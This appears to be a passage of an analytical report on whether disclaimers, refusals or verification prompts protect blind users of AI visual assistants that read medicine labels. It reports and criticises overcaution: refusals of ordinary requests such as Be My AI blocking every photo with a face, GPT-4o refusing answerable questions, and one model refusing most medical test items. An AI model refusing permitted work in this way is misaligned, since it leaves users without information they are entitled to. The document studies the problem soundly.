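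For the written questions, the disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell across the later years. For images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Averaging the four models equally gives about 10%, which is still a large fall from 2023.

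Questions about medicines are more relevant to a visual assistant. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and interactions had a disclaimer, so there was little room for a decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models or their makers may treat emotionally sensitive subjects as riskier and underestimate the danger of errors about drugs.

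Denecke and Gabarron cite studies that found much higher rates, with 70% to 100% of chatbot answers about health carrying a disclaimer. A looser definition of "disclaimer" could account for much of the gap, since a study that counts "see your doctor" will find far more disclaimers than one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues also tested the models through developer interfaces, which would not show any standing notice in the consumer app. Neither set of figures covers the models of late 2026.

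Sharma and colleagues recommend that companies require disclaimers in all medical answers, but the trials give only modest support for that. Most of these disclaimers would accompany correct information, and people would soon stop noticing them. Their other recommendation, to adapt the disclaimer to the seriousness of the question, fits the evidence better.

### When a warning is more likely to work

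A warning has to reach people when they can still act on it. Someone who agrees to a ban when she installs an app may not remember it months later, when she drops two medicine bottles and needs to tell them apart. A notice that plays when the camera recognises a pharmacy label would reach her at the right moment, though it would then be close to a verification prompt. Warnings also seem to work better when people have learned about them beforehand. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* reports a correlation of 0.49 between a label's effectiveness and a wider campaign that introduces it in advance, but only 0.12 between effectiveness and how often people were exposed to the label. A developer could explain the risk of misread doses through organisations for blind people and their training courses, so that a short notice in the app is enough to remind users of it.

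The wording of a warning also matters. Anna Grummon and colleagues combined 23 experiments on warnings for sugary drinks, with more than 16,000 participants. Warnings that named a disease the drinks can cause reduced people's hypothetical purchases by 0.35 standard deviations, about twice as much as warnings that only gave the sugar content (0.18). By that standard, "AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning for an app that reads medicine labels. A better one is "This app can read 10 mg as 100 mg and sound just as sure", which explains what may go wrong and why the user wouldn't notice. But specific warnings don't always work. The most detailed banner in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also named the harm, and it didn't reduce the chatbot's influence.

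The effort required to comply may matter most. In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, Michael Wogalter and his colleagues gave people a chemistry task with a warning to wear gloves and a mask. Both groups were informed of the danger, but far more people complied when the equipment was within reach than when they had to fetch it.

The people most at risk from a misreading also have the strongest reasons to ignore a usage restriction. A blind person at home who obeys "Do not use this app to read a prescription dosage" may have to wait until the pharmacy opens or tell a neighbour what she takes. She faces this every time she needs a label read, even though the AI would almost always have been right. A sighted user can easily comply because he can read the bottle himself.

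Be My Eyes can make a restriction easier to follow than most developers can, because its app also connects users to volunteers. If the restriction came with a button that immediately called a volunteer, following it might take a minute. This would work better if the company's terms clearly allowed volunteers to read medicine labels.

### What a restriction does in law

A restriction that users ignore may still affect whether the law treats the assistant as a medical device. In the United States, that depends largely on whether the maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA can infer this intention from the product's label, advertising, design and distribution. The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material.

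A sentence such as "not for reading prescriptions" is useful evidence for a developer that doesn't want its app classed as a medical device, but advertising can undermine it. If a company's terms forbade using the app to identify pills while its advertisement showed a blind man doing so, a regulator could give more weight to the advertisement. It is also debatable whether reading printed text aloud is a medical purpose.

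An assistant made specially for blind people may count as a medical device, whatever its terms forbid, because it replaces some of the functions of sight. The EU's definition of a medical device includes products that compensate for a disability, and the FDA already classes video magnifiers for people with low vision as low-risk devices. A general chatbot is less likely to qualify on this basis because its maker offers it to everyone.

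The EU's AI Act directly addresses users who don't follow the instructions. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. They must also try to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and can't rely on instructions alone. As under the IEC standard, banning a task does not remove it from the analysis. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which doesn't automatically include a general visual assistant.

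After an injury, product liability law may apply, though American law varies by state and courts have not agreed on when an app counts as a product. Where it does apply, a clear warning helps a developer answer a claim that it failed to inform the user, but helps less against a claim that the design was defective. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design generally can't rely on a warning instead. An injured user's lawyer might ask why the app read out a dose from a blurred photo when it could have asked for another photo.

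The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts will consider its presentation, including its warnings, along with its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The survey by Garg and colleagues would make it hard for a developer to argue that reading medicine labels was an unforeseeable use.

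Developers can't always exclude liability by contract either. Be My Eyes' terms require users to waive all legal claims over Be My AI's output "in every jurisdiction around the world". But the new directive bars companies from contracting out of the liability it imposes, and British consumer law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The waiver may still discourage people from bringing a claim that a court would have heard.

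### The developer's case for keeping restrictions

A developer could accept all of this and still keep its restriction. Users deserve to know that the assistant can misread a dose, and leaving out the warning could suggest the company considers the task safe. Some people follow warnings, even if most don't. Unlike a refusal, a notice also leaves the choice to an adult who may know her medicines well and have good reasons to ask.

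A warning is so easy to add that even a small effect can make it worthwhile. Be My AI reached 25,000 descriptions a day during its trial. At that volume, if one photo in every 1,000 showed a pharmacy label, the assistant would read about 9,100 labels a year. A notice that persuaded two people in 100 to check an answer they would otherwise have trusted would lead to about 180 more checks. If the assistant misread 2% of the labels, three or four of those checks would be of wrong answers. These three rates are invented, and most of the errors would not have caused serious harm, but preventing one overdose would justify the warning.

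The best objection is that a warning may reassure the developer more than it protects the user. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that warnings can offer "a false sense of protection". A team that has written "Do not use for medication" may stop testing how the assistant reads medicine labels, because users aren't supposed to ask it to. The restriction would then make the product more dangerous for those who still ask. A ban can also harm people who obey it, if they have no other way to read the label and so guess what it says.

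A developer can avoid much of this by telling people how to use the assistant more safely as well as what it can't do. For medicine labels, that might be: "This app can misread the name or strength of a medicine. If you are not sure what you are holding, call a volunteer or your pharmacist before you take it." The woman with the two bottles could follow that instruction and keep using the app, as long as she could reach one of them by phone.

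## Whether refusing specific tasks works

If an assistant reads out a medication dose with a warning, the user can ignore the warning and act on the dose. Refusing to read the dose withholds that information. But refusal prevents injuries only if the assistant recognises which requests to decline, and if the people it turns away do something safer than trusting the AI. Developers have measured recognition fairly well for some kinds of request, but there is very little evidence on what people do after a refusal.

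### How developers build a refusal

A developer can train a model to refuse a specific kind of request by showing it many examples paired with refusals. For GPT-4V, OpenAI used photos of people with questions such as "What is this person's personality type?" and trained the model to reply that it couldn't help. A harmless photo and a harmless question can be dangerous together, so OpenAI also replaced key words in written requests for illicit advice with pictures. In OpenAI's own tests after this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for an unfounded conclusion about a person.

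System instructions, which the developer places before the user's request, are quicker to write. An example is "Do not state the strength of a medicine." The developer can change them without retraining the model, but a careless instruction can cover far too much. *Audo-Sight* (2025) describes an assistant for blind people with an instruction not to talk about the visual appearance of a person or thing. Taken literally, this instruction would stop the assistant from describing a shirt.

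The developer can also run a separate classifier, a program that scores the request, the image or the draft answer and blocks anything above a set score. OpenAI ran text recognition on images sent to GPT-4V and scored the resulting text, so that users couldn't get around the filter for typed requests by sending a photo of a written one. Audo-Sight uses simpler code that filters its replies for listed phrases. One of them, "you won't be able to do this", could easily appear in a useful answer about a locked door. A classifier works even with a rented model, and the developer can test it separately, but it can use only the information the developer passes to it.

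For medicine labels, that information has to include the photo, because a filter that checks only words would let "How many?" through. The classifier also has to infer why the person is asking, as with the question about the blue cap.

A user's purpose may become clear only over several turns. The woman with the two bottles might ask what is on the table, learn that it is a pharmacy bottle, ask what is printed below the name, and then ask for the number on the last line. She never mentions a dose, but the last answer gives her one. To catch this, the classifier needs the photo and the earlier turns with each new question. However, using the whole history can also make the assistant keep refusing after she has put the bottle away and photographed a cereal box.

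### When most refusals are mistakes

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the requests it looks for are rare. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 requests to a visual assistant concern medicine. A detector that stops 95% of the medicine requests (its sensitivity) and lets through 97% of the others (its specificity) would stop 190 requests correctly and 294 by mistake.

| | Medicine requests | Other requests | Total |
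|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Answered | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 60% of the refusals are mistakes, because wrongly refusing 3% of a large group produces more refusals than correctly refusing 95% of a small one. To reduce mistakes to one refusal in ten at the same sensitivity, the developer would need a specificity of about 99.8%. A detector trained to find pharmacy labels might reach that, since the labels look much alike, but the developer would have to test it on photos that blind people take.

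Most of the correct refusals also withhold correct answers. If the assistant reads medicine labels with 98% accuracy, about 186 of the 190 people it correctly refuses would have heard the right information. The 484 refusals therefore prevent about four misreadings of medicine labels. Preventing four may justify the refusals if the errors are dangerous and people have a better alternative, which is the comparison the threshold formula makes.

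If the detector targeted only the most dangerous medicines, a larger share of its refusals would be mistaken. If ten of the 10,000 requests concern high-alert medicines, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would refuse nine or ten of them and wrongly refuse about 300 others. About 97% of its refusals would be mistakes, and users would have good reason to think the feature was broken.

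### Refusals in the diary study

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, VisionPal declined 59 of the 549 answerable questions, including 28 about text and 15 requests to identify people or objects. The researchers had placed no restrictions on the model, so the refusals came from GPT-4o itself. A developer who uses another company's model can inherit refusals which that company designed for its users in general.

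Most of the text refusals concerned privacy, not danger, but the app still read out medical labels that included some participants' full names. A model trained this way might refuse to read a pharmacy label because it shows the patient's name but read a blister pack of the same tablets, which has no name on it, so any protection against an overdose would be accidental.

The app also gave some users details of their own appearance but repeatedly refused another user's similar questions. The wording of the request and the composition of the photo seemed to affect the result. The app gave false information roughly twice as often as it declined to answer, so the refusals did little to keep false answers from users.

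Not all participants wanted the app to be more cautious. One, after the app refused to describe people's appearance, wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that the refused information is often the hardest for blind people to get privately, because it is too sensitive to show a sighted helper. They suggest that developers instruct a model to alert users to sensitive content without blocking it.

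### What happened when Be My AI stopped describing faces

A model can consistently refuse a narrow class of request. OpenAI reports that GPT-4V refused to identify people more than 98% of the time in internal tests, which used photos of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees. This rule is easy to apply because the model can detect a face and the question "Who is this?" without identifying the person. A rule against reading any pharmacy label would be easy to apply for the same reason, but a rule that depends on which drug is in the bottle would require the model to read the label first.

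The 98% figure covers requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI gives no matching figure for how often the model mistakenly refused harmless questions about people. Blind testers soon found that the limits went well beyond naming people. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, had called the tool "extraordinary", but ID Tech's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that he was disappointed when it stopped telling him about people's faces. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, the system blurred faces and no longer described people, although it still described their surroundings.

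In September 2023 Be My AI went further and began rejecting any picture with a face in it. David Redmond, who used the app and wrote about the episode at the time, recalls "an extreme level of upset" and heated arguments in Facebook groups. People who had heard their children described for the first time could no longer get those descriptions. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes sided with its users and distinguished identifying a person from describing one. It argued that sighted people can see faces by looking around, and that blind people need descriptions to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The descriptions returned the next day, without a public explanation.

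Redmond took the privacy concerns seriously. The app had once told him someone's name without being asked, so the refusal to identify people was less reliable in use than the 98% suggests. He compared the dispute to one with a taxi driver who objects to a guide dog. Society has settled that the passenger's right to travel with the dog comes first, but has not yet decided whether a blind person's right to a description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have their face analysed.

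A developer who wants an AI to refuse to read medicine labels could repeat the face filter's mistake by blocking every photo that contains a pharmacy bottle, whatever else the photo shows.

### Refusals of health questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have rules on medical advice that govern what customers do with a model, but none of these rules requires the model to refuse when someone asks what is printed on a bottle. OpenAI bars users from relying on its services for tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. OpenAI said it had not changed how its model behaves. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required businesses that offer medical guidance through Claude to have a qualified professional review it, and Google's terms for developers have barred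 them from using Gemini to provide medical advice.

Most models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 2% in Zulu and none in English. This suggests that a developer should test refusals in every language its users speak. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 medical answers, even when the questions were potentially hazardous.

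*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused ten and its Claude Fable 5 refused three, while no other model refused any. Most of Opus 5's refusals were in response to questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about their patients.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical exam questions and 99.4% of cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the exam questions and none of the rare-disease cases. Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals, because 83% of the exam questions Fable 5 missed, mostly by refusing, were answered correctly by all three other models. Fable 5 also answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases and refused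 the other.

Many of the refusals came back as empty text, and others contained clinical reasoning that the service had blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues take this as a sign that the block was applied to the model's output. An app developer has to turn the empty reply into a message, or a screen reader user may hear nothing and not know whether the app has refused or crashed.

None of these four tests used photos of medicine labels, so they can't show how often a current assistant refuses to read one. They show that models of similar ability can have very different refusal rates on health topics. A developer who changes models may therefore change what users can find out without writing a new rule.

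### Where refused users go

No published study appears to have measured what blind people do after an assistant refuses to read a medicine label. The closest large study, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measures whether people stay in a chat. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the study compares users who were refused with similar users who got an answer. Because people with risky requests may leave early anyway, this comparison is needed to estimate the effect of the refusal itself.

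Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 samples, each covering one model and one group of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained text repeated or escalated the refused request. Asking repeatedly could also get someone an answer about a medicine label. If an assistant refuses 95% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks three times has a 14% chance of getting an answer.

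The conversations were typed, came largely from enthusiasts and testers, and concerned requests that a moderation tool had scored as risky. More importantly, the logs end when the user leaves, so they don't record whether the user then asked another chatbot, rang a friend or gave up.

Interviews give examples of where people turn when an assistant doesn't help them, but not how often they do so. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who had used ChatGPT for mental health support and switched to Gemini after several refusals. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users, eight of whom had turned to a person when the app couldn't help them take a usable photo. One helper told the caller to switch on the light. In these cases the app had tried to help and failed, rather than refused, and someone who would accept a volunteer's help with a blurred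 label may not want to reveal what medicine she takes.

Users can undo the benefit of a refusal by guessing or by switching to a less accurate app. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant refuses to read a medicine's strength for 1,000 people, 20 of whom would have heard a wrong one. Half ring a pharmacist and get the right answer. The other half try a general chatbot that is 95% accurate because it gives no help with framing the photo. It gives 25 of them a wrong strength, so the refusal has increased misreadings from 20 to 25, even though half the users did what the developer hoped. A different split could reverse the result.

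A developer could replace some of the invented figures with real ones. An app that also connects users to volunteers can count how many users call a volunteer within ten minutes of a refusal, although it can't detect a call to a neighbour or a question to another app. The developer could also ask a sample of users the next day how they identified the medicine, with "I guessed" as one of the choices. People may be reluctant to admit guessing, so the count of guesses would probably be too low.

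### Refusing less

An assistant can read part of a label and refuse the rest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, use the term "safe completion" for an answer to a borderline question that gives safe, general guidance without the details that could do harm. To test whether models can do this instead of refusing, they built 31,920 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The approach suits a question about how a drug works, but it suits a label less well, because general advice about blood-pressure tablets doesn't tell the woman which bottle she is holding. A partial refusal for labels therefore needs a different way to separate what the assistant answers from what it refuses.

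| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every medicine label | Nearly all misreadings by this assistant | Misreadings by other apps, and wrong guesses | All help with the label |
| Read the text word for word but give no dosing advice | Errors from rewording, converting units or working out a dose | Misread names and numbers | Explanations and arithmetic |
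| Refuse only when the photo is poor | Guesses at text that the photo doesn't show clearly | Errors on clear photos | Time, or the answer if no photo is good enough |
| Refuse only for high-alert medicines | Misreadings of dangerous labels that the assistant identifies correctly | Dangerous labels that it takes for harmless ones | Help with the medicines that matter most |

Reading word for word is the easiest limit to defend, because blind users still get what is printed on the label. The assistant reads out "Take two tablets twice daily" but declines to say whether the user should take another tablet now. However, a model that tends to replace unusual words with expected ones can still do so when told to copy the text exactly, even if it follows the instruction as well as it can. Calling the reading "verbatim" may also make the user more confident in it.

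Refusing poor photos withholds far fewer correct answers for each error prevented than refusing a whole topic. In Garg and colleagues' test of product photos, GPT-4.1 made roughly 12 errors on flawless photos and 284 on flawed ones. Rejecting every flawed photo would have prevented about 96% of the errors but withheld about 850 correct captions, or three for each error prevented. If a model read medicine labels with 98% accuracy, refusing them all would withhold 49 correct readings for each misreading prevented. The comparison is rough because the test scored product names and not doses, but it supports setting limits by photo quality rather than by topic.

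That rule needs a separate check of image quality, because VisionPal's model often answered when it couldn't read the text. The rule could also reject 61% of pictures like these, which would be unacceptable if each rejection ended the conversation. It would be reasonable if the assistant explained the problem and helped the user take a better photo.

A refusal limited to high-alert medicines is the least safe of the partial rules. The assistant can still misread methotrexate as folic acid, and a user who has learned that it refuses to read dangerous bottles would hear "folic acid" as an assurance that the bottle is safe. She would trust the misreading more than if the assistant had no safety rule.

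### The right to read one's own medicine

Disability scholars object both to the results of these decisions and to who makes them. *Cripping AI* (2026) argues that companies set limits to protect social norms and their own interests as well as users, and that the limits can withhold information blind people need, such as who is in a picture. It also questions who defines photo quality, since sighted people can often find useful information in pictures that researchers call poor. A rule against poor photos will mostly turn away people who can't see the screen, even though it may look neutral.

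Refusing to read a medicine label is harder to justify on privacy grounds than refusing to name a stranger. The stranger hasn't agreed to be identified, whereas a user who asks about her own prescription is usually the only person at risk. Sighted adults may read their medicine labels even when they are tired or have lost their glasses, and nobody asks them to prove that they will read correctly. Refusing to read the label for her treats her as less able than they are to judge a risk to herself. This argument is weaker when she is measuring a dose for a child.

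One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had been talking to a chatbot about how alcohol affected him as he aged when it said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. "You're infantilizing me," he said of the suggestion, since he already knew he could see one. Another interviewee had come to accept a refusal that told him to seek help. He was glad of the referral partly because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre and could act on it.

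The safety reply is that an unreliable assistant can't give a blind user equal access to a label, because equal access requires an accurate reading. A sighted person sees the actual strength on the bottle, while a blind user may hear a false one and have no way to check it. Clinicians in the same study made a related argument about mental health. One said that it is best to defer to a human professional, in keeping with the principle of doing no harm, because nobody knows how a user will interpret an AI's answer. Clinicians also recognised that a referral can feel like abandonment.

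Much of the disagreement depends on facts that a developer can find out. If the assistant misreads the strength on one label in 20 and a pharmacist answers the phone within a minute, a refusal protects the user and barely reduces her independence. If it misreads one in 1,000 and she has nobody to ask, the refusal mostly takes away a good source of information. Xie and colleagues propose that an assistant redirect sensitive requests to a human helper instead of declining them, which would partly satisfy both sides but would not keep a prescription private. Where no helper is available, the case for refusing to read a clear photo of a label is weak unless the developer has evidence that people do something safer after the refusal.

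## Whether asking users to verify catches errors

An assistant that asks users to verify its answer, instead of refusing, still gives them the full answer and lets them decide what to do. This prevents an injury only if the check can expose a misreading, and some prompts are much better suited to that than others.

| Prompt | Example | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Please verify this information" | Whatever the user thinks of doing |
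| Confirmation | "Press OK to confirm that you have checked" | A tap |
| Second photo | "Turn the bottle slightly and take another picture" | A new image, usually read by the same model |
| Expected value first | "What strength do you think this is?", before the assistant reads it | The user's memory or records |
| Second reading | The app reports whether another company's model agrees | Another model, usually with the same image |

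### How many errors survive a check

The share of labels with an uncaught misreading equals the misreading rate times the chance that the user's check misses it. If an assistant misreads the strength on 2% of labels and the check misses 30% of those errors, six errors per 1,000 labels go uncaught, compared with 20 without the check. If people tap "OK" so automatically that the check misses 95% of errors, 19 of the 20 go uncaught.

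A check may catch most errors in general but miss the ones this assistant makes. If two AI models each misread 1% of labels and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one label in 10,000. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 60 labels in 10,000. The table assumes that two wrong readings always match.

| Out of 10,000 labels | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors |
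|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,801 | 9,860 |
| Only one model wrong | 198 | 80 |
| Both models wrong | 1 | 60 |

Disagreement between the models is a useful warning even though they share some errors. The models disagree on 80 labels, and the first reading is wrong on 40 of them. A reminder with every answer would play 10,000 times, and 100 of those answers would be misreadings.

When the models share errors, they agree on 9,920 labels and are wrong on 60 of those, so their agreement lowers the chance of an error only from 1% to 0.6%. That is still above the 0.4% limit worked out earlier for a user who could ring the pharmacy. If hearing "Two readings agree" also makes her less alert to errors, adding the second model could leave her worse off.

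### How often models share errors

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) separates errors a person makes on their own, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label. A second person rarely makes the same slip, but a confusing label can mislead both people. ISMP therefore warns in *Independent Double Checks* (2019) that even an independent check is less likely to catch an error caused by the label.

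Two models reading one photo face the same glare and missing edge. They have also learned from similar text, so they may fill a gap with the same expected word, as models from four companies did when they turned "cirto" into "Grito".

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when from different companies. The 60% leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is a different measure from the repeat rate in the table. The questions also weren't about photos of labels.

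A developer would have to measure the repeat rate on medicine labels, which takes many photos. With a 1% error rate, 5,000 labels would yield only about 50 misreadings by the first model. If the second model repeated 30 of them, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

Taking a new photo for the second model should help, since it removes one cause that the two readings share.

### What happens when two nurses check

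Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and pharmacies report the best results. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices cites two studies of pharmacy work in which an independent check caught 95% of errors. At that rate, a check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

Double-checking can help nurses catch medication errors, but they can still miss many. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose in a simulated emergency. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that hospital policy required two nurses to check or one that needed a single check. All the nurses in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% and 9%, respectively, caught the wrong dose. That error was harder to spot than a wrong name on a vial because the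 dose depended on the patient's weight.

The trial was so small that its result for the dose error is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The two groups also gave different drugs, insulin and the sedative midazolam, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy requires.

A newer simulation trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair did both single checks and independent double checks, in randomised order. The nurses caught 66.3% of the planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. Double checks therefore missed about 22% of errors, twice the 11% expected if two nurses each missed 33.7% independently.

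Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% or so expected if the two checks were independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs (67.0%) than alone (73.0%). Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The researchers describe this as social loafing, in which people perform worse because someone else shares the task.

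Having a second model check the answer may make the user less careful, though it won't make the first model less accurate. The woman with the two bottles may stop feeling the tablets once her phone announces a double check.

Independent checks are rare in real wards. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 got an independent one. Another 3,296 got a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

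When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Nurses may have checked more carefully when they had a reason to, or the more careful nurses may have been the ones who asked for a check. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a compulsory prompt may not work as well as a check that someone chooses to make.

Researchers still disagree about the overall evidence. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found too little good evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. In the largest trial, which covered 129,234 doses on three wards, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 with double checks. But the trial's researchers counted errors from charts and incident reports, which miss many errors.

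ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* replied that all seven studies in the review that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checks. But in one of the seven, from 12 rural hospitals, nine of ten errors reached patients despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check. That result is hard to reconcile with ISMP's claim, though the numbers are too small to show that double checks do harm. ISMP doesn't recommend double checks even for every high-alert medicine, and argues that a few well-placed ones work better than many.

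### Checks in name only

Nurses often record a double check without doing most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation for hospital staff, the median participant performed one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found mostly practical reasons for skipping checks, such as interruptions, a heavy workload and having no second nurse nearby. Some nurses also skipped checks because they thought the risk was low or trusted a colleague's accuracy. A blind person at home may have all of these reasons to skip a check. She may be busy, have nobody to ask, and trust an app that has been right for months.

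Stating the answer first can also weaken a check. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects five units and is more likely to see five. An assistant does the same when it says, "This is 10 milligrams. Is that correct?", because the user hears the number before she has tried to recall her own.

Alert fatigue is a familiar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. In a 2009 study by Thomas Isaac and colleagues, clinicians accepted only 9.2% of drug interaction alerts.

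Many of those overrides were probably sensible, because a patient may already take both drugs safely under supervision. An override rate therefore doesn't show how many dangerous errors the doctors let through. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

Someone who photographs three medicine bottles a day would get about 1,100 reminders to verify a year if the assistant added one to every reading. With a 1% error rate, about 11 of those readings would be wrong. If the assistant warned her only when two models disagreed, and the second model repeated 60% of the first one's errors, she would get about nine warnings a year, and the first reading would be wrong in four or five of those cases. She would get no warning of the six or seven errors that both models made, but she would have much more reason to take a warning seriously.

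### Less reliance and better-placed reliance

Making people trust an assistant less doesn't necessarily help them. A good prompt to verify makes users doubt wrong readings more than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 readings are wrong and a prompt leads users to disregard one reading in ten at random, they avoid, on average, two misreadings but lose 98 correct answers, and some may then guess.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.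 The benefit was greater among people who enjoy demanding thought.

Expressions of doubt can help too. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. If the same phrase appeared before every reading, users couldn't tell which ones to doubt, so a developer needs a confidence score that can distinguish good readings from bad.

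The 2024 trial by Bo and colleagues had less encouraging results. It tested three methods: the disclaimer described earlier, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, and giving advice without stating the answer directly. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve the overall balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

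Participants in these experiments could work on the problem themselves. Someone asked to choose a low-carbohydrate ingredient can look at the meal, but the woman with the two bottles can't read the label herself. Making her wait 30 seconds or decide first would help only if she remembered something useful.

### How blind people check AI answers

Blind people catch many errors when they check, but they also miss many. Garg and colleagues cite a study of a prototype that recognised common foods, such as tinned goods, fizzy drinks and bags of crisps. Blind participants identified only half of its errors, even after several attempts, possibly because many of the products had similar shapes and sizes. Pharmacy bottles can be just as alike, and touch can't reveal a misread digit on the label.

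The interviews by Alharbi and colleagues show why some checks work better than others. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of their office phone, then rang it to make sure and reached the school counsellor's line. Another looks up unfamiliar brand names online. Both checks use a source that the AI's answer could not have influenced.

Searching online for a medicine's name is less useful than ringing an extension to check that the number belongs to that phone, because the search tests only whether the name is real. It might show that no drug has the garbled name the assistant read out, but if the assistant reads "folic acid" on a bottle of methotrexate, the search will confirm that folic acid exists.

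Challenging the assistant isn't a good check either. The participant with the wrong extension told Be My AI about its mistake, and it apologised. When another participant asked whether the object it had called a hiking pole was really a white cane, Be My AI repeated that it was a hiking pole. Neither an apology nor a repeated answer proves whether the first answer was right. Asking "Are you sure?" adds evidence only if it makes the model examine the photo more closely.

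Many of the people interviewed learned an app's limits by trying it where mistakes would do no harm or where they already knew the answer. One tested Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. This is a sensible way to learn that an assistant invents things, but a long run of correct answers about shirts and snacks is weak evidence that it will read small digits on a curved label correctly.

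They disagreed about whether an assistant should state its confidence. One said a score of 80% or 90% would help in deciding when to find a person to read a document instead. Another doubted that a score could mean much, since the software has no correct copy of the document to compare with its own reading. A third only wanted to know whether the app was working and had no time for more detail. A developer could satisfy most of them by having the assistant mention its confidence only when it is unsure of a reading, and then name the doubtful part, such as "I can't tell whether the first digit is 1 or 7."

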